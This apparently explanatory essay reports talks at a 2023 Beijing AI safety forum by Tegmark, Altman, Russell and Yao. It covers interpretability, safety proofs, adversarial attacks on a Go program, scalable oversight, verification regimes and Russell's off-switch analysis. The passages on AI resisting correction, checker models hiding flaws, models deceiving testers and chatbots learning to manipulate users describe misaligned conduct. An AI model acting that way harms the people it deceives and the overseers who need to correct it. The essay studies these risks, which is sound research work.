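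Tegmark focused on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Its least ambitious use is to diagnose whether a network can be trusted, much as a driver should know whether to trust a car's brakes without needing to understand the car. With more understanding, researchers could change a network to make it more trustworthy. He hoped to extract everything a network had learned, rebuild it in another system and prove that the new system would do what people want.

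His clearest example was a small network that his group had trained to add numbers modulo 59. This means starting again from 0 after 58, much as a clock starts again after 12, so 57 + 5 gives 3. The researchers showed the network some of the possible sums and held back the rest. During training it gave each number a position in an internal space, and at some point the positions formed a circle. The number a then sits at the angle

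2πa / 59

Adding the angles for a and b gives 2π(a + b) / 59. A full turn leads back to the same point, so this is the right position even when the sum passes 58. The rule works for every pair, so once the network had arranged the numbers in a circle, it could also solve the sums it had never seen. A network trained on ordinary addition arranged the numbers in a line, and one that had only memorised its examples scattered them at random. A researcher could therefore tell from the picture whether the network had learned the rule.

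Most networks are harder to interpret, partly because training doesn't favor an orderly arrangement of neurons. Swapping neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output. Tegmark's group gave every neuron a position in space and penalized each connection according to its strength and length, since long connections also use more resources in a brain. The network for modular addition then separated into three modules and combined their answers, somewhat like a majority vote.

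Other examples came closer to his larger ambitions. David Bau's group in Boston had found how a GPT model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and had edited the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. Tegmark's own group had built a tool that finds a formula behind a table of numbers. It trains a network to fit the data, uses the network's gradients to find ways of splitting the problem into simpler ones, and solves those. From data on moving objects it recovered Einstein's formula for kinetic energy,

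E = mc² (1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1)

and also Newton's approximation, ½mv². This is extraction in miniature: the researchers could throw the network away and keep the formula. But physicists already knew the formula, so they could recognise it when it appeared. Nobody has a list of what a large language model knows to compare with what comes out.

Tegmark used the board game Othello to answer LeCun, who had said that language models have no knowledge of the reality behind their text. Researchers had trained a language model to predict the next move in written sequences of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. They found a representation of the 8 × 8 board and its pieces inside the network. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the network was using it. The experiment refutes the claim that predicting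 the next token can never produce a world model. It doesn't show that text is enough to learn about the physical world, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, while much of what LeCun had in mind is never written down.

Tegmark used Go as a warning. His audience knew that AI had beaten Ke Jie, China's best player. Researchers then found that a player could get a top Go program to surround some of the player's stones while the player surrounded the program's. If the loop was big enough, the program did not detect the threat until it was too late. Tegmark said that one member of the team beat the program in more than half of their games without a computer's help. Some of the same researchers later tested several defences against such traps and found new attacks that beat each of them. Tegmark wanted proof as well as testing because years of superhuman play had not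 revealed the weakness.

### Proofs of safety

Tegmark proposed running powerful systems only if they came with a proof that they were safe. A computer that demands proof-carrying code blocks every program that lacks a proof of good behaviour, whereas a virus checker blocks only programs it can show are malicious. He wanted black-box networks to learn a skill, and other AI tools to extract the skill and turn it into proof-carrying code.

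People could not write such proofs for a system much more intelligent than they are, but the system could write them itself. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 and 97 work takes a single multiplication. In a formal proof, each line must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a short program can check even an enormous proof. People would then have to trust only that program, which they could understand completely. A superintelligence that wanted to deceive them could not write a valid proof of something false because, as Tegmark put it, "no matter how smart it is, it cannot do the impossible."

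This is a good answer to the worry that people can never check the work of something smarter than themselves. Deciding what to prove is harder, because someone has to define "safe" mathematically for a system that talks to people, writes software and acts in the physical world. LeCun had the same problem with his cost functions. A proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and the outside world that the checker cannot test. Finally, some of what a network learns, such as how to recognise faces, may be impossible to extract as a short formula like the one for gravity.

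Interpretability has advanced a good deal since 2023, but proofs of safety have advanced much less. In 2024 Tegmark's group tried to convert small networks into Python programs automatically, and succeeded on 32 of 62 simple tasks. Anthropic found millions of recognisable concepts inside one of its Claude models. In 2025 it traced some of the steps by which another model reached its answers, but got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Researchers led by Jason Gross proved minimum accuracies for 151 small networks that only had to pick the largest of a few numbers. As of late 2026 no developer has published a proof that a general-purpose language model is safe. Researchers can diagnose and edit parts of large models, but the full extraction that Tegmark hoped for still works only on small ones.

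Success would also weaken Tegmark's political argument, because the shared danger gives rivals a reason to cooperate only while the control problem remains unsolved. A country that could prove its superintelligence obedient would know that the winner of a race would keep control, so it would again have a reason to race. Tegmark did recognize that obedient machines could also serve terrorists, and he ended by discussing policy.

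### The pause and the comparison with drugs

Tegmark told the audience that the March letter asked them to stop almost nothing he had heard about at the conference. Its GPT-4 limit would mainly have affected "some Western companies", so Chinese researchers could easily support it. A pause would have disrupted little of their work and given them six months to catch up. Americans who worried about China were harder to persuade. Chinese developers have since built models stronger than GPT-4, so the same limit would now affect them too.

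In September Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". By then more than 30,000 people had signed the letter. His explanation suggests that companies, like countries, may each prefer that everyone slow down but do not want to do so alone.

Tegmark said in Beijing that the pause was meant to make AI more like biotechnology. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the city's supermarkets until it has persuaded government experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. Its competitors must do the same, so none of them gains an advantage by neglecting safety. In his view, weak safety rules can damage an industry more than strict ones. He thought biotechnology was enjoying a golden age under its rules, while investment in nuclear power had collapsed after the accident at Fukushima.

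The comparison shows that an industry can flourish when its products need approval before sale, but it is less helpful on how to approve AI systems. Drug regulators have clinical trials, which expose a limited number of volunteers to limited harm. Nobody had an equivalent test for whether an AI system would escape human control, and testing a sufficiently capable system might itself be dangerous. Drug approval also works country by country, because a bad medicine mostly harms the people who take it. A country that approved only safe AI would still be exposed to unsafe AI from other countries.

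This led him back to China's role. He said the country could help lead research on trustworthy AI and had a growing voice in setting rules. He also credited it, as one of the oldest surviving civilisations, with a tradition of long-term thinking, and welcomed the mention of AI risks in its Global Security Initiative, a foreign policy programme. As a guest who wanted his hosts' help, he had reason to praise them, and he offered no evidence that an old civilisation regulates technology with more foresight.

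### Zhang Yaqin's questions

Zhang then joined Tegmark on stage and asked whether the gap between the wisdom to invent things and the wisdom to control them had grown since 2017, when Tegmark's institute held a conference that produced 23 principles for AI. Tegmark said it had. He said AI had become powerful faster than most of his colleagues expected, and the wisdom to manage it had come more slowly than they would have liked.

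Zhang also asked whether Life 3.0, Tegmark's term for life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software, might combine carbon and silicon. Tegmark answered that people with pacemakers were already "life 2.1". He stressed that Life 3.0 could take many forms, and he hoped for one with feelings and compassion rather than unconscious machines pursuing some banal goal.

Tegmark gave no numbers when asked to rate the governance of AI in China, Europe and the United States from one to ten. He said that humanity as a whole deserved a low grade, and that China had done the most to regulate AI, followed by Europe and then the United States. That ranking was defensible in June 2023, when China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. But the Chinese rules mostly dealt with content and the treatment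 of users rather than the disasters Tegmark had described. He expected the United States to follow sensible European rules, as he thought it had begun to do on privacy. The European Union adopted its act in 2024, but the US Congress has not passed anything comparable.

Near the end Zhang disagreed with LeCun, "just to cause a little bit of debate". LeCun had said that AI already had something like the quick System 1 but lacked the deliberate System 2. Zhang, who had long worked on self-driving cars, thought System 2 was within reach and System 1 was the hardest part. An experienced driver relies on muscle memory that nobody knows how to put into a machine. Developments since then support Zhang's view. Language models have become much better at solving problems step by step, while robots still struggle with physical tasks that people do without thinking.

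Tegmark called this a good point but did not choose between them. He predicted that AGI would be "nothing like transformers", the network design behind ChatGPT, and that present models would at best be components of it. He said that whenever researchers worked out how a language model did something, the method turned out to be clumsy, so understanding these systems could make them more efficient as well as safer. LeCun had teased him as a "doomer", but Tegmark said he was the more optimistic of the two about understanding future AI. He and Zhang signed a joint statement on AI safety in England that October, according to Tsinghua AIR.

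### The Toronto debate

Tegmark and LeCun met again on 22 June at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, to debate whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Tegmark and Bengio argued that it did. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it did not.

In interviews with The Hub beforehand, the two sceptics gave different reasons. LeCun expected engineers to build superintelligence eventually and to make it safe. He added that if criminals got powerful AI, the far more numerous good people would have better AI. Mitchell saw no sign that machines with goals of their own were coming, and thought society had enough layers of protection to survive people who misused AI. She also called claiming to have built something that could destroy humanity "great marketing". Asked why a machine would want to harm anyone, Bengio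 said that survival and control help with almost any goal, much as Byrnes had argued in response to LeCun's paper.

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, describes the debate from Tegmark's side, as he admits. Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, while LeCun thought it about as small as the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's blunt dismissal helped LeCun by making him look moderate.

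The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained support won. At the start, 67% agreed that AI was an existential threat and 33% did not, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported 61% to 39%, but a reader later quoted a corrected result of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a three-point swing and names LeCun and Mitchell as the winners. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives a four-point swing, possibly because of rounding.

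A notice from Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The net swing cannot show how many people did, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The number of people who answered the email is also unknown, so the shift could be due to who replied. Tegmark's side lost under the rules, but nearly two-thirds of those who voted afterwards still agreed with it.

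## Sam Altman on 10 June: a call for Chinese help with AI safety

Tegmark had argued that China and the United States should cooperate on AI but said little about how. Altman opened the safety forum the next morning with two proposals and a suggestion about where to start. He was the only one of the five who ran a company building the most powerful systems, so his appeal drew more attention and more distrust than Tegmark's.

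### From the Senate to Beijing

On 16 May Altman had testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He asked for a new federal agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards, and for independent audits of the models. He mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, as a precedent for international oversight. He also thought the United States could set standards that other countries would adopt.

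Altman then went on a world tour, which Synced puts at more than 20 countries on five continents. Fortune China (2023) describes a queue in London that ran up several flights of stairs and into the street for a 985-seat hall, and campaigners there who wanted AI development paused. Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's proposed AI law took effect. *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, Zheng's article for Bloomberg, recalls that this put him at odds with European regulators. He withdrew the threat within days.

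The day before the Beijing speech, Altman was in South Korea, where he called for coordinated international regulation. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who met him, wanted international standards "with a sense of speed". Three days after Beijing, Altman told an audience at Singapore Management University that he was travelling partly to escape the Silicon Valley bubble, according to the university.

China was an unusual stop because OpenAI had no business there and Altman appeared only on a screen. LongPort billed the talk as his first speech to a Chinese audience and announced a live stream on Weibo and WeChat. Zheng notes that Brad Smith, the president of OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, had named BAAI as one of the three frontrunners in AI innovation.

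### The speech

Altman began with the existing faults of AI systems. He called them serious, but said that they had received most of the world's attention and that he was confident of progress. He was more concerned about what would come next. According to Global Times (2023), he predicted that AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within a decade and could eventually out-produce some of the largest companies. OpenAI had published almost the same forecast in May. Altman said that AI would create shared wealth and greatly raise living standards if countries managed the risk together. Neither Synced nor Global Times reports a reason for the ten-year figure or an explanation of how the wealth would be shared.

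Altman said that great powers "may have their share of differences" but had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the most difficult times. He also cited the Chinese saying, from the *Tao Te Ching*, that a journey of a thousand miles begins with a single step.

Altman's first proposal was that countries set international norms and standards for AGI through an inclusive process, with the same rules applying everywhere. His second was that they build trust, "in a verifiable way", that everyone was developing powerful systems safely. He said he had "no illusions that this will be easy". Global Times also reports that he referred to the IAEA, but does not make clear whether he did so in this speech.

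Altman suggested that, as a first step, scientists share what they learned about making AGI safe. He wanted ways to make technical advances in safety more transparent, and he wanted researchers to share their insights more widely while respecting intellectual property. He expected this to deepen cooperation and attract more investment in alignment research. Scientists are a practical place to start because they can publish without waiting for a treaty, and others can check a published experiment by repeating it rather than trusting a rival's word.

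### OpenAI's own research

Altman offered OpenAI's work as an example and said that it had made GPT-4's answers better aligned with human values. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model, which LeCun had mentioned the day before, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version, the model treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

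1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training finds scores that fit the choices people actually made. The developers then adjust the language model so that it writes answers with high scores.

This works only as well as people can judge the answers. A rater who cannot follow a long computer program may reward one that only looks right. Altman therefore wanted to explore scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. For instance, one model can list possible flaws in another's answer for a person to check. OpenAI researchers tried this on summaries in 2022, and people with a model's help found about 50% more flaws than people without it. But the model doing the checking may miss the same flaws as the model being checked, or hide them.

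OpenAI followed up in July 2023 by setting up a team to work out how to align superintelligence. It promised the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. OpenAI has continued to publish safety research, but the episode reflects poorly on the investment that Altman said would follow.

Synced's summary of Altman's speech does not mention mechanistic interpretability, the subject of most of Tegmark's talk. OpenAI had published a study in this field only a month earlier, in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activated each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. The researchers tested how accurately each explanation predicted its neuron's activity, and only about 1,000 explanations scored well.

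### The questions

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman, questioned Altman after the speech. Altman said that OpenAI would try to make GPT-5 at some point "but not anytime soon", and that he did not know when. He had similarly told the Senate in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start within six months. He also said he hoped OpenAI could one day return to robotics, which it had worked on in its early years.

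His answer on open-sourcing was vaguer. Global Times reports that OpenAI was discussing whether to open more of its models, while Zheng reports that it planned to, as part of its safety efforts. Both say he named no model or date. Two weeks earlier in London, he had warned that open-source development lets users modify software and remove its guardrails. The statements are compatible if OpenAI meant to release weaker models and keep the strongest ones closed, but neither report says he drew this distinction in Beijing.

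More than two years later, in a single week of August 2025, OpenAI released two open language models, its first since GPT-2, and then GPT-5, which it kept closed.

The most widely quoted remark of the day also seems to have been an answer rather than part of the speech. Synced places it at the end of the questions, after Altman said that making AI safe requires understanding what users want in very different countries, and that this needs much more outside input. Synced's version of the remark is garbled, saying that China's AI "gives them the difficulty in solving many different AI systems". In the clearer version reported by Global Times and Bloomberg, Altman said that China has "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that aligning advanced systems is so difficult that it needs the best minds from everywhere.

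### Which research could rivals safely share?

Sharing safety research was the most practical part of the appeal, but Altman did not say which results he meant. OpenAI had earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, called treating safety and capability separately a "false dichotomy", because its best safety work came from its most capable models. If so, a company that shares its safety research will often share some of its capability too.

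In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. That was an easier case than human feedback, because a lock makes a bomb harder to misuse without making it more powerful. Training a model with human feedback can also make it more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained in this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same technique helped turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT.

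Some results are much safer to share than others:

| Result | How it helps safety | How it could help a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| A report that a model deceived its testers | Other developers can look for the same fault | Hardly at all |
| A test for dangerous abilities | Developers can compare models before release | A little, if developers train models to do well on it |
| A method for explaining a model's workings | Researchers can find hidden faults | It may show how to make models more efficient |
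| A method for training models on human ratings | Models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests | Substantially, because the product becomes more useful |

OpenAI's standard was that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise. Suppose a published result saves a rival six months of safety work and two months of capability work. The rival will build a dangerous system two months sooner but will need six months less to make it safe, so it will be four months better prepared. If the numbers were reversed, it would be four months worse prepared. Even in the first case, the company that published the result loses two months of its lead. Altman's condition about intellectual property would let companies withhold the result for that reason.

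Reports of failures and methods of testing would therefore have been the best place to start. A publisher loses little by sharing them, and they would have given Chinese and American laboratories a common way to discuss danger. But a description of how testers got around a model's safeguards can also help someone misuse the model, so the most sensitive details would need a private channel.

### Norms, verification and the missing institution

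The proposal for international norms did not specify what the rules would be or who would write them. Work on such rules at the time mostly left China out. ETCentric notes that American and European officials had met in Sweden in May and promised voluntary codes of conduct. Including China would have raised the question of what "safe" means. According to Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines*, China's draft rules overlapped a good deal with the European ones but also banned false or politically sensitive speech.

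Countries could have avoided that quarrel by limiting the norms to catastrophic risk. Governments disagree about what a chatbot may say about politics, but none of them wants a system that escapes its control or helps terrorists make a pathogen. Altman's remark about users in different countries suggests a broader agenda, in which developers would learn local preferences. Both aims are reasonable, but only the norms on catastrophic risk need to be the same everywhere.

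Verification was even harder. To trust a rival's development programme, a country would need to know that the rival was training a powerful model and had tested it properly. In 2023 outsiders could partly check for the training, because a large run needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few companies could make. But a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether it is training one enormous model or serving millions of customers. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a Harvard researcher, had proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check what the owner had trained. Nobody had built such a system at the necessary scale.

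Checking the tests was even less feasible. Inspectors could examine a model that a company handed over, but they would have to confirm that the company actually used that model. They also had no reliable test for whether a model would stay under control, so Altman was asking for trust in something that OpenAI could not yet verify about its own systems.

The comparison with the IAEA has some merit because the agency inspects what countries do with dangerous technology. However, its inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them. The agency also mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them. China and the United States already have these weapons and accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. A similar agency for AI would therefore constrain them least, although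 they were the two countries Altman most wanted to bring together. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow, under which each side inspected the other, are a closer match.

No organisation could have taken on the job in June 2023. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes only that November. In a later op-ed, which Fortune (2024) summarises, Altman cast AI as a contest between democratic and authoritarian visions and pointed to ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, as an example for setting norms. ICANN can enforce its decisions because it coordinates the central directory that internet addresses depend on, but AI training has no equivalent. Later still, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a body like the IAEA that would include China, perhaps built by linking the American government's AI testing centre with safety institutes elsewhere. The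 Edge Singapore reports that it was unclear whether the Trump administration would accept global guidelines that included China.

### How the Western press reported it

Bloomberg's report began with the claim that China should play "a key role" in shaping the guardrails for AI. Zheng was paraphrasing Altman. In the quotations, Altman asks Chinese researchers to help solve a technical problem, which is a smaller request than asking China to help write the rules. The paraphrase is still fair, because he also wanted an inclusive process for setting norms, and a process without China would hardly be inclusive.

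According to ETCentric's summary, The Wall Street Journal quoted Altman's hope that Chinese researchers would "make great contributions". The Journal also cited a Brookings Institution paper which found that China produced more high-quality AI research papers than the United States but fewer field-changing breakthroughs. This finding gives some support to Altman's compliment about Chinese talent. WIRED's newsletter also covered the conference.

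Four days after the speech, the conservative American site Hot Air cited Bloomberg's paraphrase in *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023) and claimed that Altman had made clear that his "knowledge-sharing" would include the Chinese Communist Party. The quotations in Global Times and Bloomberg mention researchers and great powers but not the party. Hot Air still had a point, because the Chinese government helped to fund BAAI, a vice minister had opened the conference, and a Chinese laboratory that received private safety research could not easily keep it from the state. This matters a great deal for confidential research but little for published papers, which the party can read anyway.

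### Blacklisted companies on the programme

ETCentric's report on Altman's appeal noted that two of the companies with speakers at the conference, Huawei and iFlytek, were under American sanctions. The speech itself was harmless as far as technology transfer is concerned, because Altman described research that OpenAI had largely published, and American export controls do not cover published research. Rules on catastrophic risk would also have to cover the largest Chinese developers, including those the US government distrusts, so excluding them from the conference would have defeated the purpose of the appeal.

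This reply does not address the moral objection. The US government blacklisted iFlytek in 2019, accusing it of helping to repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. An aligned system serves its users' intentions whether or not they are good, and a police force that wants to track a minority also wants reliable, obedient software. Altman's case for sharing alignment research is strongest for work on systems that nobody can control, and weaker for methods that make a product follow orders better.

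### Did OpenAI have anything to lose?

A commentary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation criticized Altman for not mentioning that ChatGPT was unavailable in China. It said he sounded like the leader of an advocacy group on responsible technology rather than the head of a company creating the danger. OpenAI also restricted access in Hong Kong. The company may have had nothing to lose from the appeal, since it had no Chinese customers and talk of cooperation made it look responsible. The audience did not seem to mind, and TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* reports widespread cheers.

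OpenAI's absence from China also counts in Altman's favour, because he had no sales there to protect by flattering his hosts. The speech exposed him to attacks like Hot Air's in the United States, whose government he was asking to regulate his company.

His conduct in Europe is better evidence for the sceptics. OpenAI did have customers there, and when the European Union was about to adopt binding rules, Altman said the company might leave. In Beijing he supported rules that had not been drafted and inspections that nobody could yet carry out. He may have been sincere both times, since a company can want global rules on extreme risks and still object to a particular law. But he made no commitment to his Chinese audience that OpenAI could be held to, such as a date for publishing its safety tests or an invitation to Chinese researchers to examine GPT-4.

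## Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and the other talks at the safety forum

Altman had asked for more research on alignment, and the researchers who spoke after him on 10 June explained what it involved. The best known of them was Stuart Russell, who in July described his subject as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

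Russell appeared in a dialogue with Andrew Yao, who won the 2000 Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation. Russell had already given a talk at Yao's institute at Tsinghua University in November 2022. The talk's abstract (Tsinghua IIIS, 2022) includes the main idea of Russell's remedy, that AI systems should be uncertain about their objectives.

### Why a fixed objective becomes dangerous

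Press reports of the forum quote Russell's warnings but give little of his reasoning. *Safe AI*, his slides from another event that spring, starts with what he calls the standard model of AI. Under this model, people give a machine an objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve it. This causes trouble because the machine gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out.

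Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of staff time to divide between treating patients and cleaning wards. With x hours of treatment, patients benefit by

√x + √(100 − x)

but the managers tell a scheduling system only to maximise treatment. The hospital starts with 20 hours of treatment, which gives a benefit of 13.4. A weak system that can move only 30 hours raises treatment to 50 and the benefit to 14.1, so the managers are pleased. A stronger system moves every hour to treatment, nobody cleans, and the benefit falls to 10.

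In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result of this kind for goals that compete for limited resources. Russell cites their work in his slides for the claim that better AI produces worse outcomes when the objective is incomplete. LeCun's gradual tests could miss such a flaw, since the weak scheduler made things better.

A fixed objective also gives a machine a reason to resist correction. A scheduler can't get anyone treated while it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would count the off switch as an obstacle. LeCun proposed writing the objective carefully, but Russell assumed that nobody could write it completely and looked for a design that would be safe even with an incomplete objective.

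### How uncertainty can make a machine accept the off switch

In Russell's design, the machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it is uncertain about what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. He calls this problem an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows how the payoff depends on what happens.

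A household robot might, for example, be considering whether to sell its owner's old piano. The sale is worth +10 if the owner wants the piano gone and −12 if the owner is attached to it. The robot can sell at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner can press the off switch or let the sale go ahead. The expected payoffs depend on how sure the robot is that the owner wants to sell:

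| The robot's choice | 60% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | 1.2 | 9.78 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, if the owner never makes mistakes | 6 | 9.9 |
| Wait, if the owner makes the wrong choice 10% of the time | 4.9 | 8.9 |

If the sale has a 60% chance of being good, selling at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. Waiting for an infallible owner to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner will prevent a bad sale. The robot therefore gains 4.8 by leaving the switch alone. When the owner presses it, the robot learns that the sale would have been a mistake, so it has no reason to resist.

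In the last row, a robot that is 99% sure does better by selling at once than by consulting an owner who errs one time in ten. If that owner pressed the switch, the robot would still calculate a 92% chance that this was a mistake. The robot's deference depends on its uncertainty and on how reliable it estimates the owner's judgement to be, so the deference can disappear as the robot learns more.

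That is acceptable if the machine is right to be confident. But Ryan Carey, a safety researcher, showed in 2018 that errors in the machine's model of people can make it ignore a shutdown command it should obey. If the model leaves out the possibility that the owner loves the piano, no amount of evidence will make the robot consider it.

Inferring people's wishes from their behaviour is also hard because people make mistakes. Someone who loses a chess game did not necessarily want to lose, so the machine needs a theory of human mistakes as well as of human wishes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, since the same moves could come from a good player who wants to lose or a bad player who wants to win.

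Russell's research centre at Berkeley describes its aim as "provably beneficial" systems (Russell 2023, *Progress Report*). Any such proof would depend on assumptions about people that engineers would have to check in other ways. But Russell's proposal, unlike LeCun's, gives the machine an incentive to accept correction when its objective is wrong. The remaining difficulty is building it at scale. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant that helped people build houses in the game Minecraft without being told the design, but as of late 2026 no leading chatbot runs on a full assistance game.

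### Whose preferences should the machine serve?

Yao raised a problem that doesn't arise in the piano example, which has only one owner. According to Wallstreetcn, he said that people needed to solve their own problems before they considered how to control AI, and he asked how to stop them from building powerful machines that sacrifice others to their personal goals. He probably meant that no technical method could choose between people's conflicting goals for them. He also wanted a governance structure urgently, so he is unlikely to have meant that work on control should wait until people settle their conflicts, which they have never done.

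There is a mathematical reason to agree with him. Suppose a machine must choose between a park and a car park for two neighbours, and adds up their scores:

| | Park | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 10 | 0 |
| Chen | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |
| Total if Chen's scores are doubled | 10 | 12 |

The park wins with the original scores, and the car park wins if Chen's scores double. Yet Chen would make the same choices in either case, including choices between gambles, because doubling every score preserves the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps between them. The machine can therefore learn what Chen wants by watching Chen, but not how much Chen's wishes should count against Li's, so somebody has to supply that weight.

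Concordia AI lists making AI decisions "reflect everyone's interests" among the subjects of the dialogue, but doesn't report a formula from either man. Counting votes avoids comparing how strongly people hold their preferences, but it can leave the machine without a winning option. With three voters and three options, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

Yao also warned against assuming that machines are fair. They might try to change human behaviour, he said, or "more accurately, the owners of machines" might want to, with the intention hidden inside complex programs. Wallstreetcn attributes the remark to Yao, although it resembles one of Russell's standard warnings. Russell's slides give the example of social media, where a system that maximises clicks can learn what people want but can also make them more predictable and so easier to please.

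Suppose a system has 100 articles to show a reader who clicks on half of all ordinary articles. If it shows only ordinary articles, it gets 50 clicks. Suppose it instead starts with 20 extreme articles. The reader clicks on only 30% of them, but they change the reader's tastes enough that the next 80 articles get clicks 80% of the time, for a total of 70 clicks. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click would never do this, but one that maximizes clicks over time might, even if nobody at the company intended it.

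In his slides, Russell called manipulation an "inevitable consequence" of reinforcement learning with rewards that depend on how people respond. This is too strong, because a system must also be able to change people and must discover that doing so increases its reward. In experiments on Facebook during the 2020 American election, published a few weeks after the forum, switching users to a chronological feed for three months did not measurably change their political attitudes. The evidence that chatbots can learn to manipulate people is stronger. In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the few who were easy to fool while treating the others normally.

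This is also a problem for Russell's remedy. A machine rewarded for satisfying the preferences people end up with has a reason to give them preferences that are easier to satisfy. If it is rewarded only for satisfying the preferences they started with, it would have to ignore the ways education and experience change people's minds. Designers need a rule for which changes are legitimate, and they cannot derive one from people's behaviour.

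Russell's and Yao's concerns differ most over a machine's owner. A machine could be uncertain about its owner's wishes, learn them from behaviour and accept being switched off, and still help the owner exploit everyone else, as Yao feared. It would satisfy the three parts of Russell's design if "human" meant only the owner. But fair rules about whose interests count would not help if nobody could make the machine follow them. The accounts of the dialogue record no open quarrel, and the two men's answers are compatible, but a country could make a good deal of progress on one problem while neglecting the other.

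### GPT-4's answers and the race between companies

Russell told the forum that nobody had achieved AGI and that large language models were one piece of a puzzle whose final shape was unknown. He said ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not "answer" questions, because they do not understand the world. On this view, answering a question means consulting beliefs about the world, whereas a language model produces the kind of text that people tend to write after such a question.

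The distinction explains why a model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, but it is hard to test. In Tegmark's Othello example, a network trained only to predict the next move formed and used an internal picture of the board, which is at least part of what it means to consult a belief. Models have since become far better at answering difficult questions, so Russell's claim is now a less useful guide to what they can do.

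Russell's doubts about understanding did not make him less worried. People write with goals in mind, so a system that learns to imitate their writing might acquire goals of its own. *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, quotes him as saying that he asked Microsoft whether GPT-4 had internal goals, and that the company replied, "We haven't the faintest idea." Russell sits on the institute's academic committee.

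Russell's slides distinguish two kinds of goal that a model might pick up. Some goals refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants coffee wants to drink it personally, and a machine that copied this goal would want the coffee for itself. Wanting coffee is harmless, but "become Ruler of the Universe" is a goal of the same kind. Other goals can be shared, such as painting a wall or limiting climate change. A machine that pursued one of these safer-sounding goals at any cost would still be optimising an incomplete objective.

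Russell wanted AI to become a science in which engineers can connect what they build to how it will behave. An aeroplane's designers can show how its shape and engines keep it in the air, and he said nobody could explain a language model's behaviour in this way. Joseph Sifakis, another Turing Award winner at the conference, had a similar standard. According to Synced, he would call a system explainable only if a mathematical model that people understand could describe its behaviour.

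In his slides, Russell also proposes enforcing such a standard by building Tegmark's demand for safety proofs into computer hardware. This would constrain careless companies as well as careful ones, but only if chip makers everywhere took part.

Russell was most worried about competition between technology companies, which he said had declared that they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks. He warned that people might then lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans. Yao described the time before AGI and an arms race as a window for agreeing on governance, whereas Russell described a race that had already begun. They may have had different races in mind, since Yao was talking about international cooperation and Russell about companies. The two later worked on this together, as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West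 Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records. In July 2025 Russell was still asking for less of an "arms race mentality", according to Yicai Global's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*.

### Who else spoke

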